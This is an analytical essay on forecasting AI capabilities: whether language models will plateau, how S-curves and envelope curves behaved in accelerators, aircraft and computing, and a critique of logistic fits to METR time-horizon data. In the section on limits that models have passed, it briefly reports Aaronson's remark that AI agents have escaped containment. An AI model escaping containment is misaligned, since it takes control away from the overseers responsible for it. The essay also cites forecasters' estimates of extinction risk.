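Byrnes's reasoning starts from how a transformer works. To produce each token, the model passes its whole context through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Someone reading a textbook cannot understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A model that knows none of these concepts would have to work them out one after another, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers. It can write notes to itself, but it has to read them with the same fixed weights,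 so it would find them as unintelligible as the textbook. A human student might need weeks with the same books, but her brain would change as she studied.

One commenter replied that writing removes the limit on consecutive steps. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to T × L consecutive steps, although each token carries much less information than the layers that produced it. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that its early layers can quickly absorb, and to try another explanation when one fails. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but doubted that automating AI research would require learning a whole new field, since much of that research still offers easy gains using concepts that models have already learned.

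Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. His evidence is indirect and includes an apparent consensus among mathematicians that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. He wrote that before November 2026, when Claude, guided by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof shows that a language model can help produce a very long, correct chain of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can invent a concept and then build on it, which is the ability Byrnes doubts.

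The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens one of Byrnes's comparisons. In 2025, he answered the objection that someone would already have found a much better kind of AI if one existed by pointing out that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. He also doubted that billions of dollars of investment would necessarily have produced a proof. Heavy investment in language models, the kind of AI he considers a dead end, has since produced one.

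Others also see continual learning as the main gap, though they disagree about how hard it is to fill. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, which leaves time for a few years' work on continual learning but not for a long stall.

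### Ruthenis, LeCun and Marcus after the mathematical proofs

Ruthenis's early 2025 essay attributes the limits of language models to how they generalise. In this account, a model memorises many templates and can solve problems close to them. Long projects gradually lead away from the templates, so the model loses track. More training adds templates, so the model can keep going for longer, but it never learns a general way to stay on target. Ruthenis expected language models to be no more than useful tools by the 2030s, and in the comments gave about a 20% chance that someone could turn them into a system capable of rapid self-improvement.

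Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved maths, the essay's other predictions might no longer hold, but did not expect this to happen. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is not the same as solving maths, but few single results could come closer. METR's measurements are also hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that models were still as bad at staying on target as GPT-3.5. A time horizon of a work week might conceivably come from a bigger stock of templates, but that stock would have grown much faster and proved much more useful than Ruthenis expected.

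Yann LeCun's argument concerns the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes why he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops world models that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. LeCun restated his case in Seoul on 12 October, as reported in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argued that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepted that language models do very well at programming and maths, but said this is because the sequences involved are predictable, while most information from the real world is much less so.

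LeCun's explanation predates the Riemann proof but already covers it, since a formal proof is a sequence of symbols that follows strict rules. Advances in maths therefore hardly test his view. He and Randall Balestriero have since offered more relevant evidence. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, reports on their study of 29 October, in which they claim that a small, well-trained model represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If they are right, a model's size is a poor guide to how well it understands the physical world, but language models may still be improving at this.

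Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but kept his view that current AI is far from general intelligence. He emphasised Alpöge's months of guidance, and had heard of no new concepts or techniques in the proof. He also pointed out that Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised maths that people had spent years writing. Medicine, business and robotics have no comparable resource. Marcus compared the achievement to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

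The point about human guidance is probably the least durable of these, because the next system may need less of it. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge himself said Claude had far outpaced him towards the end. The point about checking is stronger. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help maths more than other fields, and the proof fits that prediction. Yudkowsky also thinks the methods work wherever people can test the results. He and Marcus disagree about how much important work has testable results, and above all about whether AI research does.

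### Separate curves without scepticism

Someone can expect language models to level off and still think that AI is dangerous or that powerful AI is near, though people often assume otherwise. LeCun expects them to level off, and in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Byrnes also expects language models to level off, but he puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 90%, according to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*.

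Byrnes expects the danger to come from a different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI. He regards the human cortex as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for our small genome to specify, that let people invent farming, science and computers without being redesigned. Researchers have not worked out how the algorithm does this. Once they do, he thinks they will be able to train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power used for language models in 2022.

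Byrnes also expects very little warning. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, going from unimpressive AI to superintelligence takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes estimates that it will take between 0 and 30 person-years in the paradigm he expects. A chart of the best AI at each date would then stay flat before jumping almost vertically. He guesses that the jump will come in 5 to 25 years. Ruthenis similarly expects a new approach in perhaps 5 to 15 years and, by default, human extinction within a year of that.

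The brain is evidence that a far more efficient learner than today's models is possible, but not of how long researchers will take to find one or whether their first version will work well enough to improve so quickly. Byrnes concedes that the outside view is against him, because very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Few of these had an industry spending billions of dollars a year to find them, as the AI industry does to find better AI.

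Fitting a separate curve to each paradigm can also bring a forecast date forward when no new paradigm arrives. If the current method improves faster than earlier ones, averaging them together gives a rate that is too slow. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over the 15 months to November 2026, the historical rate implied 4.5-fold growth, and the 2025 rate about 10-fold. METR's most recent rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, would have given 18-fold growth if it had applied throughout. A forecaster who used only recent models would have done better here. Reasoning models are an obvious possible cause of the speedup.

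### Limits that language models have passed

Critics of the paradigm view say its record is poor, because language models have kept passing the limits people announced for them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said the time to worry would be when AI agents escaped from containment and solved famous maths problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say they never doubted the latest achievement and name another that would really impress them.

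The apparent AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised many people, whatever they thought about paradigms. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner the evening before the news, where someone guessed that an AI proof was still several years away. Yudkowsky says that a week earlier forecasters were still predicting 2035. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Olle Häggström (2026) recounts that within days of the news a fellow researcher told him AI could not be truly creative because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

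Defenders can reply that these limits came from different people with different reasons, and that some have held up. Proving a conjecture does not contradict Byrnes's claim about new concepts or LeCun's about the physical world. AI also remains much weaker at messy work than at self-contained tasks. 80,000 Hours describes attempts to measure this gap by having AI manage a simulated vending machine and a real café and shop. It lists the nature of the gap as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI.

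The reply preserves the claim that limits exist but makes them less useful for forecasting. A limit that ruled out solving famous conjectures and completing week-long software tasks would have changed most forecasts considerably, but one that rules out only new conceptual frameworks might not affect when AI can do a month-long software job. The many failed predictions are also a reason to give the next proposed limit a fairly low probability unless it comes with a specific mechanism, as Byrnes's does.

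### Where one paradigm ends and the next begins

The paradigm view also becomes impossible to refute if forecasters decide what counts as a new paradigm after seeing the results. For example, the success of reasoning models is evidence that language models had further to go than sceptics thought if reasoning models count as language models, but evidence that the old paradigm had levelled off and needed replacing if they count as a new one.

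Byrnes largely avoids this. In 2025 he wrote that language models would not reach superintelligence even with images and sound added to their training, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, or extra software around them. His claim therefore covers reasoning models, and their achievements count as evidence against it if they go far enough. His position is less clear for systems that keep updating their weights. When a commenter mentioned work by the company Sakana in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates changes to a language model's weights, Byrnes replied that this was not what he meant by real continual learning.

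Ruthenis left the boundary much more open, writing that the new approach might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". Developers make slight changes all the time, so almost any route to general AI would fit that description. The Riemann proof raises a similar difficulty for Marcus, who has long argued that deep learning needs to be combined with other methods. He describes Lean as symbolic AI, which makes the proof a success for a combined system. Someone else could just as well credit the proof to a language model that used a tool, as human mathematicians use tools.

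Fitting one curve avoids this dispute because the best result counts, whatever produced it. The forecast fails if progress stalls for long enough. To make a similarly testable forecast, someone who favours separate curves would have to define the paradigm in advance by how its systems are built, for example as transformers whose weights stay fixed during use. They would also have to name a measure, a level that such systems will not reach, a date and a probability.

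Choosing the level is hard. Byrnes offers a clear one when he says that language models will never found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. But by the time a model had done so, the forecast would be of little use. A commenter made the same complaint about the observations that Ruthenis said would change the essay's conclusions, because the commenter thought most of them already amounted to general AI. Another defended the list, arguing that easier tests have misled people before, as when Douglas Hofstadter thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence.

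Researchers could get an answer sooner by running Byrnes's test with a minor branch of maths, using models of several sizes. If scores stayed close to zero as the models grew, that would support his claim that the method lacks the ability. A steady rise would suggest that the ability comes with scale.

Companies could also test the finite-input argument against their own records. If reinforcement learning depends on automatic grading, AI's time horizon should keep growing faster on tasks that can be graded automatically than on ordinary work. In Naam's comparison, the gap between the two horizons was about five doublings. If that gap stays constant and both horizons grow at METR's recent rate, ordinary work is only about a year and a half behind.

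## What other technologies show about successive S-curves

AI developers have added two training methods since METR's record began, too few to show how often a new method arrives before the old one stalls. Other technologies have gone through many more such changes, and forecasters were already arguing in the 1960s about how to extrapolate their progress.

### Envelope curves

To draw an envelope curve, a forecaster plots an S-curve for each generation of technology that does the same job, such as propeller aircraft and then jets, and draws a smoother line along the top. In MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves*, a guide for business forecasters, this line joins the tangents of the separate curves. Forecasters who extend the envelope instead of the latest S-curve assume that a successor will appear, but they don't have to say what it will be.

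The economist Robert Ayres defended the method. As he recalled in *Turning point* (2006), he argued that the economy has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than to break. A report from the Government of Canada (1974) gave a different reason for trusting envelopes. Physical constraints limit a technology, so a forecaster can work out the next steps within those limits, such as the move from jets to supersonic flight. Unlike Ayres's argument, which requires no knowledge of the technology, this one depends on how well the forecaster knows the limits.

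By 2006, Ayres had stopped trusting the extrapolation. He listed seven drivers of past economic growth that he thought were running out, and noted that power stations and engines had made their biggest efficiency gains before 1970. He concluded that US growth "could soon cease altogether". A severe recession began within two years, but growth then resumed. When Ayres switched from extrapolating the aggregate trend to examining its drivers one by one, his forecast became too pessimistic.

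An envelope is exponential only if the successors arrive in a particular pattern. Suppose that each new technique raises the ceiling by a factor g, and that a new one arrives every T years. After t years there have been t/T arrivals, so the envelope is

E(t) = E₀ · g^(t/T) = E₀ · e^((ln g / T) · t)

and its growth rate is ln(g)/T. If each technique is ten times as good as the last and arrives six years after it, the growth rate is 2.303/6, or 0.384 a year, and the envelope doubles every 1.8 years.

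The formula does not include how fast each technique climbs to its ceiling. A technique that doubled every six months would complete its tenfold gain in 20 months and then stay flat for more than four years. Someone who measured only the climb would expect the envelope to double every six months, which is more than three times its actual rate. METR's doubling times could mislead in the same way if they come mostly from the climbing phase of one or two methods.

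If a successor arrives six years late, progress plateaus for six years. Over a 12-year period made up of six years of growth and this plateau, the average doubling time is 3.6 years instead of 1.8. The later path depends on whether the techniques build on one another. If each requires the one before, all the later ones will also be six years late, and the envelope will run parallel to its old path but permanently behind it. If researchers were developing the following technique independently, it can still arrive on schedule and bring the envelope back to its old path.

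The factor g can also change. If each technique adds a fixed amount instead of multiplying what came before, the envelope is a straight line on a linear scale, and its percentage growth falls every year.

### Accelerators, aircraft and computers

Particle accelerators are a classic example of an envelope. Long before Moore's law, the physicist M. Stanley Livingston plotted the energy of each new machine against its date. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) describes the chart as an early case of exponential growth in technology. The machines on it worked in different ways. Symmetry's *Livingston plot* explains that Van de Graaff's generator built up a high voltage by charging a large sphere with a moving belt, and that Donald Kerst modified the cyclotron in 1940 to make the betatron. For several decades, the energy on the chart rose roughly tenfold every six years. In *New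 Particle Accleration Techniques*, Sessler (1988) wrote that the envelope grew exponentially but no single technique did, and that physicists would need new techniques to stay anywhere near that trend.

The line is straight partly because of the measure. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance*, the standard chart shows the energy a particle would need to produce the same collision by hitting a stationary proton. When two proton beams of energy E meet head-on, that equivalent energy is about 2E²/mc², where mc² is a proton's rest energy. Two beams of 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts) therefore count as about 100,000 TeV. Switching from stationary targets to colliding beams therefore produced a very large gain on this measure. On a chart of the energy available in the collision, high-energy machines improve at half the rate.

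Growth slowed soon after Sessler wrote. The Tevatron, near Chicago, was then running at about 0.9 TeV per beam. It later reached 0.98 TeV and held the record until November 2009, when the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reached 1.18 TeV. Over those 21 years, the old trend would have multiplied the equivalent energy by about 3,000. Even the LHC's design energy of 7 TeV per beam is only a 60-fold gain in equivalent energy, which would have taken less than 11 years at the old rate.

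Physicists had planned a successor, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Its 20 TeV beams would have been equivalent to about 16 years of growth, keeping the chart near its line until the early 2000s. Progress fell below that line mainly because the US Congress cancelled the project in 1993 as its costs rose.

Machines that collide electrons with positrons had their own exponential chart, but one technology, the storage ring, had produced all the growth, according to *What can we expect from future accelerators*, a lecture from a 1981 summer school. So an exponential record doesn't prove that a field has already moved from one technology to another. Sessler expected the next generation of these machines to need a different design that accelerated particles in a straight line with much stronger fields.

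*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* counts three or four generations of engine behind the airspeed record, from propellers to turbojets and finally ramjets. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) tracks the record from 1903 to 1976. It rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached a speed 19 years ahead of the trend. After that it rose by 129 mph a year. Growth by a fixed number of miles per hour each year is linear, so an exponential fitted to the first decades of flight would have predicted speeds that were far too high.

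The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph) since 1976, two years after the Canadian report used speed as an example of a trend that forecasters could project. The Astral Codex Ten essay attributes this to ramjets reaching their limit and a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. Physics permitted much higher speeds. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first intercontinental missiles travelled at around 11,000 mph in the late 1950s. Governments wanted that speed for warheads, but no one was willing to pay for an aircraft that could reach it.

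Computing is the best-known example of an envelope that kept rising, through all five of Kurzweil's paradigms. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite evidence that improvement over long periods was faster than exponential, including William Nordhaus's 2007 study of two centuries of computing. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Under the envelope formula, faster-than-exponential improvement means that successors arrived increasingly often or brought increasingly large gains. *The real cost of sequencing*, a genetics paper, describes the decades of Moore's law as the sum of several S-curves, one for each innovation. On that view, engineers replaced their methods many times during what Kurzweil counts as a single paradigm.

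### How well simple trends predict costs

A chart of a trend that lasted cannot show how many other trends failed. Researchers need a large sample of trends to find that out, and forecasts that could have turned out wrong. They can get both by hindcasting, which means picking a past year, making a forecast from only the data up to that year, and checking it against what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They compared six formulas. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time t:

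cost = A · e^(−mt)

In Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls with the total quantity q that manufacturers have ever produced, because they learn by doing:

cost = B · q^(−w)

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to separate because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the sample. If cumulative production q grows as e^(kt), Wright's law becomes B · e^(−wkt), which is Moore's law with m = wk.

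A trend over time therefore did well in a sample where effort kept growing. The study can't show how well it would do if effort stopped growing, in which case Wright's law predicts a slowdown and Moore's law does not. If Benjamin Todd is right that AI progress in chips and algorithms depends on rising budgets, a trend over time will look reliable there too until budgets level off.

In the same study, a formula that combined time and production matched past data well but gave such erratic forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Fitting a separate curve to each paradigm carries a similar risk, because each curve adds three numbers (its start, speed and ceiling), and a good fit to the past is weak evidence that those numbers are right.

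The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. The team used data up to 2009 to predict the cost of electricity from home solar panels, with an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond used a different model, a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. Each shock shifts every later value, so a technology that has a bad year starts the next one from a worse position. Forecasters who fit a straight line instead, as Nagy and colleagues did, expect costs to return to the line. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. This suggests delays tend to persist, as they do in an envelope where each technique requires the one before.

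The expected squared error in this model is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows with every year of extrapolation. The table gives the square root of this expression, which is roughly the typical error measured in ordinary yearly shocks.

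| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, as the formula predicts. They were larger than a pure random walk implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs, but they matched the model closely once it included this pattern.

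Using more history reduced the forecast errors, which supports fitting the whole record. If trends had often changed permanently, old data would have made the forecasts worse. But most of the series follow a single product, such as polystyrene or beer, so they mainly test whether one technology keeps its rate of improvement. They contain much less evidence about whether a successor arrives on time.

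The sample also makes trend forecasts look more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Forecasters at the time could not have known which ones to leave out. Even for the remaining 53, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress, although few of the series were long enough to test this properly.

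Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. DNA sequencing improved fastest. The natural logarithm of its cost fell by 0.84 a year, with yearly shocks almost as large. At METR's recent rate, the logarithm of AI's time horizon is rising by about 2.3 a year. The two figures are only loosely comparable because a time horizon is not a cost, but AI progress appears to be well outside the range in which researchers have tested these error estimates. Lafond's group at INET Oxford has announced a programme to study how AI capabilities improve.

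### Steps, jumps and stalls

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis questioned whether technologies follow S-curves. They examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then improve sharply. Some rivals overtook each other more than once and others never did, whereas in the usual account a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and levels off at a higher ceiling. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) based a forecasting model called Step And Wait on this pattern and compared it with Moore's law and several other rules.

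If technologies often improve in steps, a flat stretch is poor evidence that a method has reached its ceiling. A forecaster who saw language models stall for a year might conclude that the paradigm was finished just before it improved again. Stepwise improvement is also hard to reconcile with the expectation that aggregate progress will be smooth. Some of the steps may reflect how companies release products, since data on marketed products can show improvement only when someone launches a better one.

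AI Impacts looked for much bigger jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas. Its researchers calculated how many years early each new result came, compared with the earlier trend. They called a result that came at least 100 years early a large discontinuity, and considered it convincing if the earlier trend was clear enough. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one convincing large discontinuity. Ten events produced them, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Across all the trends, these discontinuities contributed an average of 14% of total progress.

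These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggested developments that might have been discontinuous, many from people answering questions on social media. *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a separate count and found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as that paper assumes, the share would be 8%, compared with 32% in the AI Impacts sample.

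The method also detects only progress that comes earlier than the trend predicts, so a field that falls behind its trend never counts as discontinuous, however long it stalls. Particle accelerators therefore count as smooth, although the growth in energy shown by the Livingston line slowed.

Changes in the rate of progress may matter more than the jumps. Grace, who led the project, noticed a sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year. In 1987 a new family of ceramics raised the record above 90 kelvin, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking, but it counts against assuming that a new AI paradigm would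 progress at the same rate as the old one.

A forecaster who gave each technique its own curve could have predicted some of the jumps. In 1903, the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at 30 mph, about as fast as the best ocean liners were crossing the Atlantic in 1909, but it could not stay in the air for long. Aircraft then improved for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic record, because none had the range. The first nonstop crossing by plane, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner's. A forecaster could have seen that jump coming from a chart of aircraft speed and range, but not from a chart of record crossings. Grace makes the same point about missiles, whose speed was rising faster than that of planes well before they could reach another continent.

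This is good evidence for paradigm curves, but only where the challenger already exists and forecasters can measure it. It would help them forecast a rival to language models that was improving steadily in the laboratory. But Steven Byrnes expects the next paradigm to go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further research, which would leave forecasters few data points.

Grace's cases also include long stalls. Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres within about a century of their first large pyramid, and nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after a month in 1858, and its replacement took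 another eight years, mostly because too few people would support it.

### Why some aggregates lasted

Sustained demand distinguishes computing from most of the trends that stopped. Faster or cheaper chips found buyers at every step, and the revenue paid for the next improvement. Aircraft designers ran out of customers for more speed, and Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship, the Great Eastern, was far too large for the traffic of its day. In all these cases, a forecaster would have done well to ask who would pay for the next improvement, and often someone could have answered in advance.

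The cost of each step also matters. Chipmakers could spread the price of a new factory over millions of sales. Physicists needed one government, or a group of them, to approve each record-breaking machine, so a single vote in Congress could change the whole trend even when a successor was ready to be built.

Distance from physical limits explains less about when progress slows than one might expect. The airspeed record stopped and the Livingston line of collision energies bent because of the cost of going further, while physics still allowed faster flight and higher energies. Individual techniques did have limits, since a propeller or a ramjet can only go so fast, but whether overall progress continued depended on whether anyone paid for the next technique.

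The choice of examples affects any such comparison. Famous trends are mostly ones that lasted, and the systematic studies are also biased. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that covered at least ten years without gaps, which would exclude many short-lived technologies. AI Impacts had the opposite bias because it searched for jumps. None of these studies counts how often a successor arrived before its predecessor levelled off, which is the figure AI forecasters most need.

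AI shares computing's main advantage. Better models are useful in almost every industry, and developers can sell one model to millions of customers, so progress seems unlikely to stall from lack of interest, as airspeed did. Testing a possible successor to current methods also costs much less than building a particle accelerator. But AI resembles particle physics in that training the best model takes an ever larger investment by a handful of companies, and spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Judging by these cases, the aggregate curve is most likely to bend when investors or governments refuse to pay for the next increase in scale. Forecasters can watch for that without knowing which method will be in use at the time.

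## Whether a ceiling can be seen before it is reached

If investors stop paying for larger models, forecasters will probably hear about it. A training method that is running out of improvements might also give some warning, because its curve should bend before it flattens. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani looked for such a bend in METR's record and argued that the steepest growth might already be over.

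### One S-curve through METR's record

METR had tested 28 models on 170 tasks. Ge and colleagues kept the 15 that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a single logistic curve to these models' time horizons, choosing the ceiling, speed and midpoint that minimized the squared errors. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote the paper.

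That date implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizon estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, a model from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. A straight line between the two gives 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is about three and a half hours. If the curve were right, no model would ever have an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person half a working day.

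METR had also tried a logistic curve, and according to Ge and colleagues, its inflection point lay far in the future. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the teams measured errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, as Epoch AI does in its comparison of curves, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so the last few models largely determine the fit.

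METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10% adds about 260 to the sum of squared errors. Nguyen and Fithian report that GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. A logistic curve with the ceiling and inflection point above, drawn through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, puts GPT-4's at about 20 seconds. That is too low by a factor of 12, but it adds only about 13 to the sum.

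METR notes that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. That is a second or two for GPT-2 and more than an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting in minutes would make sense if METR knew every horizon to within the same number of minutes, but with these error bars the fit gives most influence to the numbers METR knows least precisely. Someone who favours paradigm curves might still like the result because models built with older methods hardly affect it, though this also means that a handful of recent models determine the ceiling.

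Those models did improve slowly for a while. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best horizon rose from 92 to 162 minutes in seven months, a doubling time of almost nine months. The measuring scale may have exaggerated the slowdown by making earlier progress look too fast. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and the leading models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 and o3.

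### Base models and reasoning as separate factors

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which gives two paradigms a curve each. They think that base models improved exponentially until more data and larger models became too expensive, and that training for reasoning then kept the overall trend going. In their formula, the horizon h of a model released on date d is

h = γ₁ · base(d) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(d))

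Here base(d) and reasoning(d) are logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale. For a model without reasoning training, reasoning(d) is zero. The two parts multiply because, in the authors' view, reasoning training needs a strong base model and then makes that model much more useful.

They fitted this model to the passes and fails on METR's tasks. The base curve inflected on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026, then four months away. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. At most seven of the 15 models had reasoning training, so very few data points determine when the reasoning curve starts, how fast it rises and where it stops.

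The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error. The last column here gives the square root, which is roughly the typical miss.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Passes and fails | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 |
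| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | Passes and fails | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Passes and fails | 2,875 | 54 |

Ge and colleagues take the gap between the second row and the last as a sign that the components are levelling off. The third row casts doubt on that. METR's exponential is a special case of the model in the last row, with the contribution of reasoning set to zero. A more general model can always match its special case if both are fitted by the same method, yet here the general model's error is more than eight times as large. The differences therefore seem to reflect the fitting methods at least as much as the shapes of the curves.

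Only the single logistic was fitted by minimising the error that the table reports, which gave it an advantage. The paper acknowledges this and says the comparison isn't fair. It also notes that each curve was tested on the data used to fit it, and that its own models have more parameters than METR's exponential. The exponential has two, the single logistic three and the model with two logistic components six.

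### What the theorem says about a straight line

The paper also contains a theorem about how S-curves combine. It multiplies k logistic curves of equal steepness, with inflection points at equal intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

In this formula, x is time, σ(u) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and α is at least 2. Ge and colleagues prove that f passes through three phases.

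| Time | Size of f | Growth rate of f |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0 | Within a factor of five of e^(kx − αk(k+1)/2) | About k |
| From 0 to kα | Roughly e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²) | Falls from about k towards 0 |
| After kα | Between 1/4 and 1 | Close to 0 |

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each logistic factor has a growth rate of 1 − σ, which is almost 1 when the factor is far below its ceiling, one half at its inflection point and almost 0 near the ceiling. The growth rate of the product is therefore roughly the number of factors that are still rising.

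Suppose each of five factors doubles every 12 months in its early phase. Their product then doubles every 2.4 months. When the first factor levels off, the doubling time rises to 3 months, and it lengthens to 4, 6 and 12 months as the next three level off. Growth stops when the fifth does.

The paper describes the middle phase as exponential growth with a shrinking base. On a logarithmic chart, this is a line that keeps getting flatter. METR's chart has never looked like that for long, and its doubling time has shortened from seven months to 3.6 months. A product of logistic curves cannot speed up like this, because each factor's growth rate only falls. The line stays straight only if a new factor starts rising whenever an old one stops, which a steady envelope also requires.

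In the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, horizon growth can speed up because the model adds 1 to the reasoning term. If fully developed reasoning multiplies the horizon by 100 (so γ₂ is 99), the multiplier is only 1.1 when the reasoning curve is at 0.1% of its ceiling, 2 at 1%, and 11 at 10%. The steps from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% take about the same time, but the first multiplies the horizon by about 1.8 and the second by about 5.5. At the inflection point the multiplier is about 50, so further progress in reasoning can only double the horizon once more.

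This difference also limits what we can learn from any fit. In the theorem, all the factors are present from the start, and one that is still tiny keeps the whole product tiny. In the fitted model, a factor has no effect until it arrives, so today's data contain no sign of a training method that someone will invent in 2028. Ge and colleagues accept that it is up to people who know the field to judge whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They also say that the assumption that factors multiply needs much more testing, and that a model with only two factors leaves out a lot, such as better data and network design.

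### The models that came next

METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. This was 40% above the ceiling of the single logistic. It did not settle the matter, because the estimate was so uncertain that one METR researcher had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

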